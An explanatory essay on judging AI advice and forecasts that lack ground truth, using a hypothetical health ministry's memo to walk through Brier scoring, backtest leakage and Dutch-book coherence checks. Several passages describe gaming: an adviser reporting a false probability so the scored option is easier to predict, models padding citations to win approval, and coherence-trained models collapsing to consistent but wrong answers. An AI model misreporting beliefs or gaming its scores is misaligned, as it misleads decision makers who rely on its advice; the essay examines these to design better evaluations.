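# Evaluating AI reasoning and strategic advice on questions without ground truth

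## Which questions lack ground truth, and what in an answer can still be judged

Evaluating an AI system usually means comparing its answers with ground truth, meaning answers that are already known or can be obtained later. For example, evaluators can run a program against its tests or compare a weather forecast with the actual weather. Much of what people now ask AI systems to write has no ground truth. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that people often turn to language models for deeply specialised advice. Some of that advice concerns questions whose answers won't be known for decades or will always be disputed. Evaluators still have to judge its quality, and the available methods include checks that related forecasts are consistent, ratings by experts, scores against other people's judgments, written grading criteria, AI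 graders, and debates between AI systems.

A hypothetical health ministry wants to run AI on patient records and scans for the next ten years. It can build its own computing centre or rent capacity from a cloud company. The ministry gives its papers to an AI system and gets back a twelve-page memo. The memo contains probabilities (a 60% chance that a new centre stays within budget, a 70% chance that rental prices halve by 2031), factual claims, such as a four-year wait for a grid connection, and a summary of thirty audits of earlier public computing projects. Its main argument is that a health service should own the machines that hold its patients' records, and its recommendation is to build. The minister has to decide in the spring and needs to know how much to rely on the memo.

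### Scoring a forecast when the answer arrives

A resolvable question is one whose answer will become known by an agreed date, through an agreed procedure. An example is "Will the ministry hold a building permit by the end of 2027?" The usual way to score a probability forecast on such a question is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the ministry has the permit by then and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

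The rule is attractive because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when p = q. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster reports q.

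An evaluator can learn very little from one forecast, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Evaluators therefore average scores over many questions, but the average can hide which kinds of questions a forecaster is good at. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine fifty coin-flip questions mixed with fifty about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips has an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. Another who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-flip average from 0.25 to 0.15 scores better overall, at about 0.1. A ministry that worries mainly about rare disasters might well prefer the first forecaster.

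### Four ways for the answer to be missing

Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can check for years, such as what rents will be in 2036. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article by the research group Forethought, places very long-run forecasts among the questions whose truth is well defined but hard to access. Such a forecast can't be given a Brier score until long after a ministry that relied on it has signed its contracts, and by then nobody will be using the model that made it. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), puts the cutoff for training on outcomes at about a year. For longer-range forecasts, developers will have to rely on human feedback instead.

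*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that apparent foresight in a backtest, a test on the past, may be memorised hindsight. For example, if a current model is asked, as if the date were 2016, what computing would cost in 2026, its training data already cover the decade in between. Instructions to ignore later events don't reliably suppress the memory. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Paleka and colleagues use the question, posed in 2021, of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and that the question has already resolved can deduce that she died before turning 100.

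The scores also can't be used to tell how much a model remembered. The usual check for contamination compares a model's performance on earlier and later questions. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four failed anyway, because a model legitimately has more information about the months near the end of its training data, and this produces the same pattern in the scores as memorisation. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of scores alone can separate the two.

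Even a small leak of outcomes into a model's training data can make its forecasts score much better. Suppose that, without a leak, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in its training data moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of the improvement that full memorisation would have brought.

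Zhang and Stadie still see a use for backtests. They show that an evaluator can estimate the inflation with an outside reference, either a jump in the model's error at a known cutoff or a second model that is clean over the same period. In models where they had planted leaks, their estimates tracked the amount leaked. It's hard to see how either reference would work over ten years. A question posed in 2016 that resolves just after a 2026 cutoff counts as clean, yet the model has data on nearly the whole decade and only the last few weeks left to forecast. A properly clean model would need training data that stop in 2016, and it would be too outdated to stand in for the one under test, as Zhang and Stadie say of clean retraining in general. *OracleProto* (2026) also warns that published cutoffs don't guarantee ignorance of later events.

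Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model on English text from before 1931, partly to study how forecasting ability declines over longer horizons. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose after the cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The model does worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web. Some later facts also leaked in, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. Finnveden had proposed using such models as a "lab" to find out which kinds of reasoning hold up over long horizons, and they may well be good for that. But the minister can't use them to find out whether the much stronger model that wrote the memo forecasts well.

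Waiting doesn't help when the outcome depends on a choice nobody made. If the ministry builds, it will know by 2036 what building cost, but it will never know what renting would have cost over the same ten years, and the advice compared the two. Epidemic modellers routinely face this problem because they can't observe an epidemic under policies that no government adopted. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) first checked whether its model reproduced events under the policy that did take effect, and only then used it to project the alternatives. That check is useful, though a model can reproduce what happened under one policy and still be wrong about the others.

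Scoring only the chosen option also gives the adviser a reason to mislead. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to the ministry. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% for building and 25% for renting. If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the ministry builds, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the adviser reports 20% for building and the honest 25% for renting, the ministry rents, and the expected score is 0.19. (The original uses a logarithmic score, with the same result.) The adviser's score improves because the ministry chose the worse option, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the false 20% is never tested because the ministry doesn't build.

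Choosing at random would restore advisers' incentive to be honest, but Hudson points out that human decision makers often can't commit to taking a bad option when chance selects it. Hudson's remedy is to have two or more advisers compete on accuracy in a zero-sum contest. This removes their motive to steer the decision, but the outcome of the option not taken still can't be observed.

Other questions have no outcome that could later settle them, such as whether "control over patient records" requires owning the machines or only holding the encryption keys, and how much delay in treating today's patients that control is worth. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating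 arguments. Most questions in ethics are conceptual, as are questions about free will and consciousness. Difficulty is not part of the definition. The Riemann hypothesis is a famously hard problem in mathematics, but it is not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof.

Practical questions often mix conceptual issues with ones that can be settled. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of voting rules contradicts itself, but whether the rules capture what people mean by "fair" is a conceptual question. If an official grades the memo's view of privacy against their own, the grade measures how much the memo agrees with them, and a vote among officials would measure how popular the view is. Cooper and colleagues try to avoid this problem by judging the arguments, which they think are easier to rate than the conclusions.

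Other questions already have answers, but no available evaluator can check them. Suppose the memo includes a long technical analysis concluding that the cloud company's method of sharing chips lets one customer read another's data. That conclusion is already true or false, but if the ministry's engineers can neither follow the analysis nor reproduce the flaw, they have no label to score against and can only go by how convincing the text sounds. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world while its developers saw only the projected prices. Which questions belong in this group depends on who is judging, so their number grows with the capability gap, the difference in ability between the model and its judges.

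### Taking the memo apart

The minister can learn more by asking smaller questions about the memo than by asking whether it is right. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) treats advice as a bundle that may include factual claims, conditional predictions, a recommended action, caveats and supporting evidence. The ministry's memo can be divided in a similar way.

| Part of the memo | Example | Check it permits |
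|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 70% that rental prices halve by 2031 | Outcome scores for forecasts that fall due soon; for the others, whether the probabilities are compatible with one another |
| Factual claims | A four-year wait for a grid connection | Comparison with a document, or a call to the grid operator |
| Arguments | A health service should own the machines that hold its records | Ratings of each step by people who know the subject; a search for the best objection |
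| Evidence synthesis | Summary of thirty audits | Comparison with the audits themselves: which ones the summary omits, and whether it reports the rest accurately |
| Recommendation | Build | Whether it follows from the memo's own probabilities and the ministry's stated aims |

Facts and near-term forecasts are the easiest parts of an answer to score in the usual way, but doing well on them doesn't show that the rest is good. Every factual claim in the memo could be correct, and the memo could still omit the four facts that matter most. A model with an excellent record of forecasting next month's prices may have no special insight into the politics of a ten-year building project.

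The recommendation is the hardest part to judge, because it depends on which outcomes the memo lists. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives a numerical example that fits the ministry if its options are building and renting. Suppose building has a 5% chance of beating its target, 65% of meeting it, 25% of a minor failure and 5% of a major one, while the chances for renting are 45%, 30%, 5% and 20%. A memo that reported only success and failure would show 70% success for building and 75% for renting, and the ministry would rent. A ministry that dreads major failure would want to know that renting carries four times the risk of one. The probabilities in the shorter memo are all correct, but leaving out the severity of failure changes the advice for that ministry. Because the ministry takes only one option, it can't tell afterwards whether it missed something important about the other.

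Della Penna adds that advice may influence the decision but "must not write its own answer key". If the ministry judges the project in 2030 by measures the memo proposed, the verdict on the advice depends partly on the advice itself. The same problem arises when an official reads the memo's persuasive summary before grading its evidence.

### What to ask of a method

An evaluation method, like any measurement, is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In a dataset built by Cooper and colleagues, people rate critiques of short argumentative texts. Four raters gave one critique of an argument for approval voting overall scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ratings look reliable on that item. Validity is less certain, because model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately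 weak and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that an AI grader could do well "in meaningless ways", by picking up on style.

For AI advice, two standards follow, and every method has to face both.

An evaluation should resist gaming, which means raising a score without improving the analysis. Gaming can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train a model on officials' approval, and officials approve of memos with many citations, the model will add more citations. Gaming is possible even when forecasts are scored accurately against actual outcomes. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who faces dozens of questions that depend on the next American presidential election. A forecaster who sensibly averages over both possible results gets a middling score, but one who picks a winner and answers every question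 as though that result were certain has an even chance of ranking first. An evaluator who compares many models and keeps the best will therefore tend to choose one that gambled and got lucky.

The other standard is whether the method stays useful once the model surpasses the people or systems that judge it. High reliability doesn't ensure this. Five reviewers who all miss the same subtle error will agree perfectly, and their agreement may make the ministry more confident than one hesitant reviewer would have. A method can also meet one standard and fail the other. For example, looking up the grid operator's waiting time is very hard to game, but it doesn't help the reader judge reasoning too advanced for them to evaluate. Researchers can test methods for both weaknesses on resolvable questions, where they know the answer and the judges don't.

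### Why some researchers want the methods ready early

Finnveden expects AI that can automate almost all economically relevant work, and cares most about how well informed governments and AI companies are around the time it arrives. Some reasons to start before then are practical. If people begin testing a system early, it will have a longer track record when the stakes rise. Developers who want models without knowledge of recent years may have to train them on data in chronological order, and must commit to that before an expensive training run begins. Another reason is political. People may support a powerful new method of inquiry while they expect it to prove them right, and turn against it once they learn that it won't.

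Forethought's article on automated research attributes part of the success of AI coding agents to how readily they can get ground truth about what works in code. As AI takes over more of the labour of research and development, tools for forecasting or policy analysis will become easy to build, and knowing whether they are any good may become the bottleneck. Forethought fears that some tools will steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, and that tools that become popular early will keep the public's trust without deserving it. Some of the remedies, such as collecting human judgments of what wise decisions look like, run at human speed, and extra AI labour later may not speed them up. Emery Cooper raises a narrower concern when introducing a set of benchmarks for conceptual reasoning. People hope that AI will help them plan for the risks of AI, but many of the tasks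 involved lack practical feedback from experience.

Ministries seem more likely to trust untested AI advice too easily than to ignore it. They have long acted on ten-year predictions from consultants whom nobody scored, and people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them. Forethought worries that AI tools for conceptual work could be adopted too easily, before anyone can tell whether they help. Still, the ministry may ignore the memo because nobody can test it, and even a tested record doesn't guarantee an audience. Finnveden concedes that human forecasting with careful score-keeping has never "taken off", although he expects AI forecasters to have an easier time. Marchal and colleagues want trust to depend on demonstrated competence and on claims that others can challenge and refute, but they acknowledge that much of the measurement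 this would take remains an open problem.

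## Checking that related forecasts obey the laws of probability

Most of the memo's probabilities concern events years away, but an evaluator can check today whether they contradict one another. Suppose the memo gives a 70% chance that rental prices halve by 2031, and in a new session the same model gives a 45% chance that they don't. The two figures add to 115%, so at least one is wrong. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

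### How to run the check

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of check, extending simpler tests by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr. They started with base questions, including 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. A model then generated logically related questions, such as whether an event would not happen, whether two events would both happen, or whether one would happen if another did. The forecaster answered each question in a separate session, without seeing its other answers. The researchers then used a formula to measure how far the answers broke the probability rule connecting them.

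The derived questions need careful wording, because two questions that look like opposites can both have the answer yes. For example, if the ministry gets a building permit in 2026, the answer is yes to both "Will the ministry hold a building permit by the end of 2027?" and "Will 2027 pass without the ministry getting a permit?" A coherent forecaster could therefore give the two questions probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Paleka and colleagues used another model call to reject sets of questions that lacked the intended relationship. They also ranked pairs of base questions by relevance to avoid combining unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice production.

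### From a contradiction to a guaranteed profit

The standard way to measure incoherence is to imagine betting against the forecaster. The forecaster's stated probability for an event is the price at which a bettor may buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the stated probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

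One direction of the theorem is easy to see. If a single distribution produced all the probabilities, every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can win in every outcome. The other direction makes the theorem useful for evaluation. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that if a set of answers allows no Dutch book, no further test of the same answers can show that they break the laws of probability. A negation check alone can't rule out other violations, because it tests only one of the rules.

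Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to compute a score. They list the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, and set M(i, j) to 1 if event i happens in outcome j and to 0 otherwise. Let p(i) be the stated probability of event i and b(i) the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. The arbitrage profit is then

max over stakes b with Σ|b(i)| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b(i) × (M(i, j) − p(i)) ].

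The inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor chooses stakes to maximize it. The cap on total stakes keeps the maximum finite, since doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. To prove this, Andrews and Sarkar let an opponent choose a distribution over outcomes to minimise the bettor's expected profit. The resulting profit is the same if the opponent moves first, by a standard minimax theorem. The bettor then does best by staking everything on the event whose stated probability differs most from the opponent's, so the opponent picks the distribution that minimises this largest difference. The profit is therefore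 zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent.

If a forecaster gives P(A) = 0.5 and P(not A) = 0.6, a bettor can profit by staking half a unit against each. If A happens, the bettor loses 0.25 on the first bet and wins 0.30 on the second. If A doesn't happen, the bettor wins 0.25 on the first and loses 0.20 on the second. The profit is 0.05 either way. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, each 0.05 below the forecaster's figure.

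Paleka and colleagues get about 0.01 for the same pair because their imaginary bettor trades under different rules. The price of a ticket rises as the bettor buys and falls as the bettor sells. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if it happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The best the bettor can do is to move A to about 0.45 and "not A" to about 0.55, for a guaranteed profit of

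−2 log(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.01.

Each trade makes the prices more coherent and leaves less to gain from the next, so the total profit grows roughly with the square of the size of the contradiction. If the pair were 0.5 and 0.51, the logarithmic measure would fall a hundredfold, to about 0.0001, while the arbitrage profit would fall only tenfold, to 0.005.

The logarithmic measure also gives higher inconsistency scores when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The pairs 0.89 and 0.01, and 0.5 and 0.6, both miss 100% by ten points and have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the logarithmic measure gives the first pair nearly 0.06, more than five times its figure for the second. That seems right for a ministry worried about rare disasters, since a forecaster who gives 1% to a disaster and 89% to its absence may mean that the risk is 1% or 11%.

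Checking all the forecasts together is practical only for small sets of events. Thirty unrelated events allow more than a billion combinations of outcomes. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Evaluators of a long memo would have to test small groups of related claims and could miss a contradiction spread over many pages.

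### Three probabilities from the memo

Suppose the case for building assumes that the country's largest hospital group will share the new centre. The memo gives a 70% chance that rental prices halve by 2031 and, in a later chapter, an 80% chance that the hospital group will move to rented computing by then if prices halve. A risk table at the back gives a 40% chance of both. The first two figures imply that the chance of both is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%, not 40%.

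A bettor can profit from the mismatch by buying the bet that both events happen and selling the other two bets. If prices don't halve, the conditional bet is cancelled and the bettor gets the stake back.

| What happens by 2031 | 1 unit on "both", at 0.40 | 1 unit against "the group moves, if prices halve", at 0.80 | 0.8 units against "prices halve", at 0.70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices halve and the group moves | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.24 | +0.16 |
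| Prices halve and the group stays | −0.40 | +0.80 | −0.24 | +0.16 |
| Prices don't halve | −0.40 | 0 | +0.56 | +0.16 |

The bettor gains 0.16 on total stakes of 2.8, or about 0.057 per unit. The logarithmic measure for these three figures is about 0.026. Paleka and colleagues count a value of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so the memo fails.

An official can run this check without being able to follow the model's reasoning about the cloud market, even if the model were far more capable than anyone in the ministry. But the check doesn't show which figure to change. The formulas of Paleka and colleagues also produce a repaired set of forecasts, here roughly 65%, 74% and 48%. These are a compromise between the three original numbers and contain no new information about rental prices or hospitals. If whoever compiled the table entered the 40% by mistake, the repair has made two good forecasts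 worse.

### Coherence and accuracy in the models of 2024

Coherence would be more useful to the minister if coherent forecasters also tended to be accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and questions that resolved in mid-2024. They ran ten checks and compared the forecasters' violations with their Brier scores. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlations below use the logarithmic measure. The middle column, which is not from the paper, shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass each check.

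| Check | Requirement | Does 50% for everything pass? | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
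| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Split or | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
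| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The correlation between consistency and accuracy varies a great deal by check. On news questions, forecasters that did worse on negation were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The three checks with the highest correlations on those questions are the ones that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50%. That makes sense, because a forecaster can pass the easier checks by staying close to 50%. The pattern is weaker on forecasting-site questions, where the correlation for the "split or" check drops to 0.20.

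Across all ten checks, Paleka and colleagues highlight correlations of 0.85 on forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on news questions. The questions explain only part of the gap, because the two figures also use different measures. The 0.49 uses the logarithmic measure, while the 0.85 uses one that compares each contradiction with the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times. The news questions give 0.66 with that second measure, and the forecasting-site questions give 0.62 with the logarithmic one.

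These numbers come from about a dozen forecasters, several of which are the same model with and without written reasoning. With so few, a correlation of 0.49 isn't clearly distinguishable from zero. Better models may also be better at both forecasting and staying coherent. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and got 0.55 on forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined coherence scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did on both sets, though not always by a wide margin.

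They also left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This made their hypothesis harder to confirm, because a model that was very inaccurate and very incoherent would have raised the correlation. The exclusion matters for the ministry because the correlations describe forecasters already known to be better than a constant 50%, and nobody could apply that filter to ten-year questions.

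### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar ran a larger test on more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used stock returns, where an evaluator can generate sets of events automatically and know exactly how they are logically related. They picked two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. The model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range.

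Four ranges of returns, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side, yield 14 events when their combinations are included. The model answered each question in an independent session. In one especially incoherent set of answers, it gave 0.4000 to a modest fall and 0.3833 to a modest rise, which add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to a return in either range. A bettor would make a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 by buying a third of a unit of each part and selling a third of a unit of the combined event.

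GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model the researchers studied most closely, was the most coherent of the fifteen models, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. That profit is small, but rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of it, since the model gave its answers to four decimal places. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, almost a hundred times as much.

The models' Brier scores were much closer together than their arbitrage profits, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Among the fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 possible pairs by arbitrage profit, but only 32 by Brier score. This is probably because a Brier score depends partly on luck in how the market moved on those days, whereas arbitrage profit doesn't depend on outcomes.

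That precision makes arbitrage profit a reliable measure on this task. Whether it measures forecasting skill depends on the correlation of 0.91, which comes from a single domain. Memorised outcomes could also have inflated that correlation, since a model trained on them would have been both more accurate and perfectly coherent. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests that none of the models had memorised much from late 2025.

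Forecasts showed more incoherence when the questions were more closely linked. When the questions covered two stocks, adding events that involved both raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely anyway, because adding events can never lower this profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size, and still found more incoherence in the sets with tighter logical links. If this carries over to policy work, a memo whose forecasts depend heavily on one another needs more checking than a list of separate predictions.

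Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which a self-described novice offered a gut feeling of 70%. Anchoring is a plausible explanation. If seeing 70% raises the answers to both "Will the return fall in this range?" and "Will it fall outside this range?", the two probabilities add up to more than one. An official who mentions the minister's hopes for a project while asking for forecasts might have a similar effect.

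Giving the model useful information didn't reliably make its forecasts more coherent either. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but instructions on how to use those frequencies and a recent headline about the company each made it considerably worse. Averaging five answers to each question helped only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Most of its incoherence therefore wasn't random noise.

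The same procedure works on questions whose outcomes won't be known for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Paleka and colleagues had earlier built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve in 2028. An evaluator can therefore score a ten-year forecast for coherence on the day it is written. It is unknown whether that score correlates with accuracy over ten years, since both studies measured the correlation on questions that resolved within days or months.

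### Coherent forecasters who know nothing

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without knowing anything about the subject. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1, and they are consistent with each other. Someone who gives each of the four ranges a 25% chance, whatever the stock has been doing, is just as coherent.

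A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks above but fails the full linear program on stock returns, because four exclusive ranges at 50% each add up to 200%. The dogmatic forecaster and the one who always says 25% pass any check of this kind, so to catch them an evaluator needs outcomes, or at least someone who can see that the forecasts ignore the evidence.

Models pass this check much more easily when they are asked all the related questions together. When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect in political, economic and other forecasts. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the answers from separate chats allowed a Dutch book. Within one conversation, the rate fell to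 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case out of 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared set of beliefs across conversations.

This matters for the ministry because the model wrote the memo in one go and could make its figures agree as it went along. A contradiction in the memo is therefore a bad sign, but finding none is little reassurance. Officials would learn more by putting the memo's questions to the model one at a time, in new sessions. This would test the model's forecasts more than the memo itself, but if the model gave 70% in the memo and 50% on another day, the minister would know that the 70% may be unreliable.

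### Repairing the forecasts

If more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more coherent might make it more accurate. Dragonevskiy supports this idea by extending a result by Predd and colleagues to prove that moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, improves its total Brier score whatever happens. For example, if a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5 and not-A a probability of 0.6, moving them to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the total squared error by 0.005 whether or not A occurs.

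Paleka and colleagues tried the idea with ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates a logically related one, asks a base model both, repairs the answers so that they are consistent, and reports the repaired answer to the original question. They used GPT-4o-mini as the base model and repeated the repair up to four times. When the related question was the negation of the original, the average negation violation on news questions fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But violations of the conditional check more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

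Patches based on paraphrases did better, lowering the Brier score to 0.175. Patches based on expected evidence lowered it to 0.173 and also reduced violations on most of the other checks. Paleka and colleagues still concluded that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks outside the patch.

The proof concerns the total score over all the questions in a set, so the negation result doesn't contradict it. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to A and 0.6 to "not A", and A happens. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Switching to that pair lowers the total squared error from 0.40 to 0.32, but raises the error on A alone from 0.04 to 0.16, because it averages a good forecast with a bad one. A system that reports only the answer to the original question can therefore get worse. Something like this may have happened with the negation patch if the model found negated questions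 harder.

The evidence for an effect in the other direction is better. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, with no reward for coherence. On the 2028 questions, its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, although it did worse on the negation check. Learning to forecast seems to improve coherence somewhat, which fits the idea that coherence is a by-product of skill.

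### Training models to be coherent

Several researchers propose training models to be coherent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers usually reward each answer on its own, so training never penalises contradictions between answers. They would add a term that scores related answers together, either as a strict constraint or as a penalty with an adjustable weight. Andrews suggests using arbitrage profit as the penalty and a second model to search for questions on which the first contradicts itself. Such training needs neither outcomes nor human labels, so developers could apply it as easily to questions about 2036 as to questions about next week.

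All of these proposals keep some other training signal alongside coherence. Pres and colleagues want one to prevent trivial solutions, and Andrews lists "Coherence is not enough" as the first limitation of the approach. Dragonevskiy's experiments show what can happen without that other signal. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions while penalising it for the profit a bettor could make from its answers. Its typical incoherence on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the model became more coherent by becoming less accurate, and it answered questions that required a chain of inferences no better than chance. In these collapses, the model either gave 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

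Adding a Brier penalty on statements of known truth largely solved the problem. In ten new runs, incoherence stayed very low and factual accuracy was slightly higher than in models trained without the betting penalty, although two runs missed the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The models were small and the questions came from templates, so the results may not carry over to the systems a ministry would use. But a similar collapse has appeared in video reasoning. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can settle on answers that are consistent but wrong, such as marking nothing when asked to mark objects in a video.

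The remedy is hardest to apply to long-range forecasts, where the ministry needs it most. A developer can anchor a model to known facts about geography or last year's prices, but there are no known facts to anchor it to on the politics of a building project in 2036. Training could make the model's long-range forecasts agree with one another without making them any better, and nobody could tell from the coherence score whether they had improved.

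Training would also weaken coherence as a measure of quality. The correlations with accuracy come from models whose developers, as far as anyone knows, were not optimising for these checks. Once developers do, a good score may reflect the training rather than forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues warn of this and suggest having an adversary look for checks that the model is likely to fail. Overconfidence can also make scores misleadingly good, even without special training. Dragonevskiy found that an off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters scored close to zero on incoherence, but most of its answers were probabilities near 0 or 1, which easily satisfy many of the checks.

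Evaluators can hold some checks back from developers, but those checks have to differ from the others in more than wording. In another of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a model trained on one phrasing of "not" was still far more coherent than an untrained model on a phrasing it had never seen. Training only on negations and rewordings left the model about as incoherent on "and" questions as before. An evaluator who suspects that a model was trained on the checks would do better to test a different logical relationship and to include some questions that resolve soon, because a coherent forecaster who knows nothing will get a poor Brier score on them.

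## Checking that forecasts and recommendations fit together as a whole

Forecasts can obey every law of probability and still be absurd when taken together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an AI agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. Austria is one of those countries and 7% is less than 8%, so a bettor could not make an arbitrage profit from the two forecasts. But together they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is an 87.5% chance that it invades Austria, which even someone with no forecasting skill can see is wrong.

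The ministry's memo could contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that at least one of the five big cloud companies leaves the country by 2031, and a 9% chance that the ministry's likely supplier, one of the five, does. Unless there is some reason to think that supplier is much more likely to leave than the others, the 9% is far too high or the 10% is far too low.

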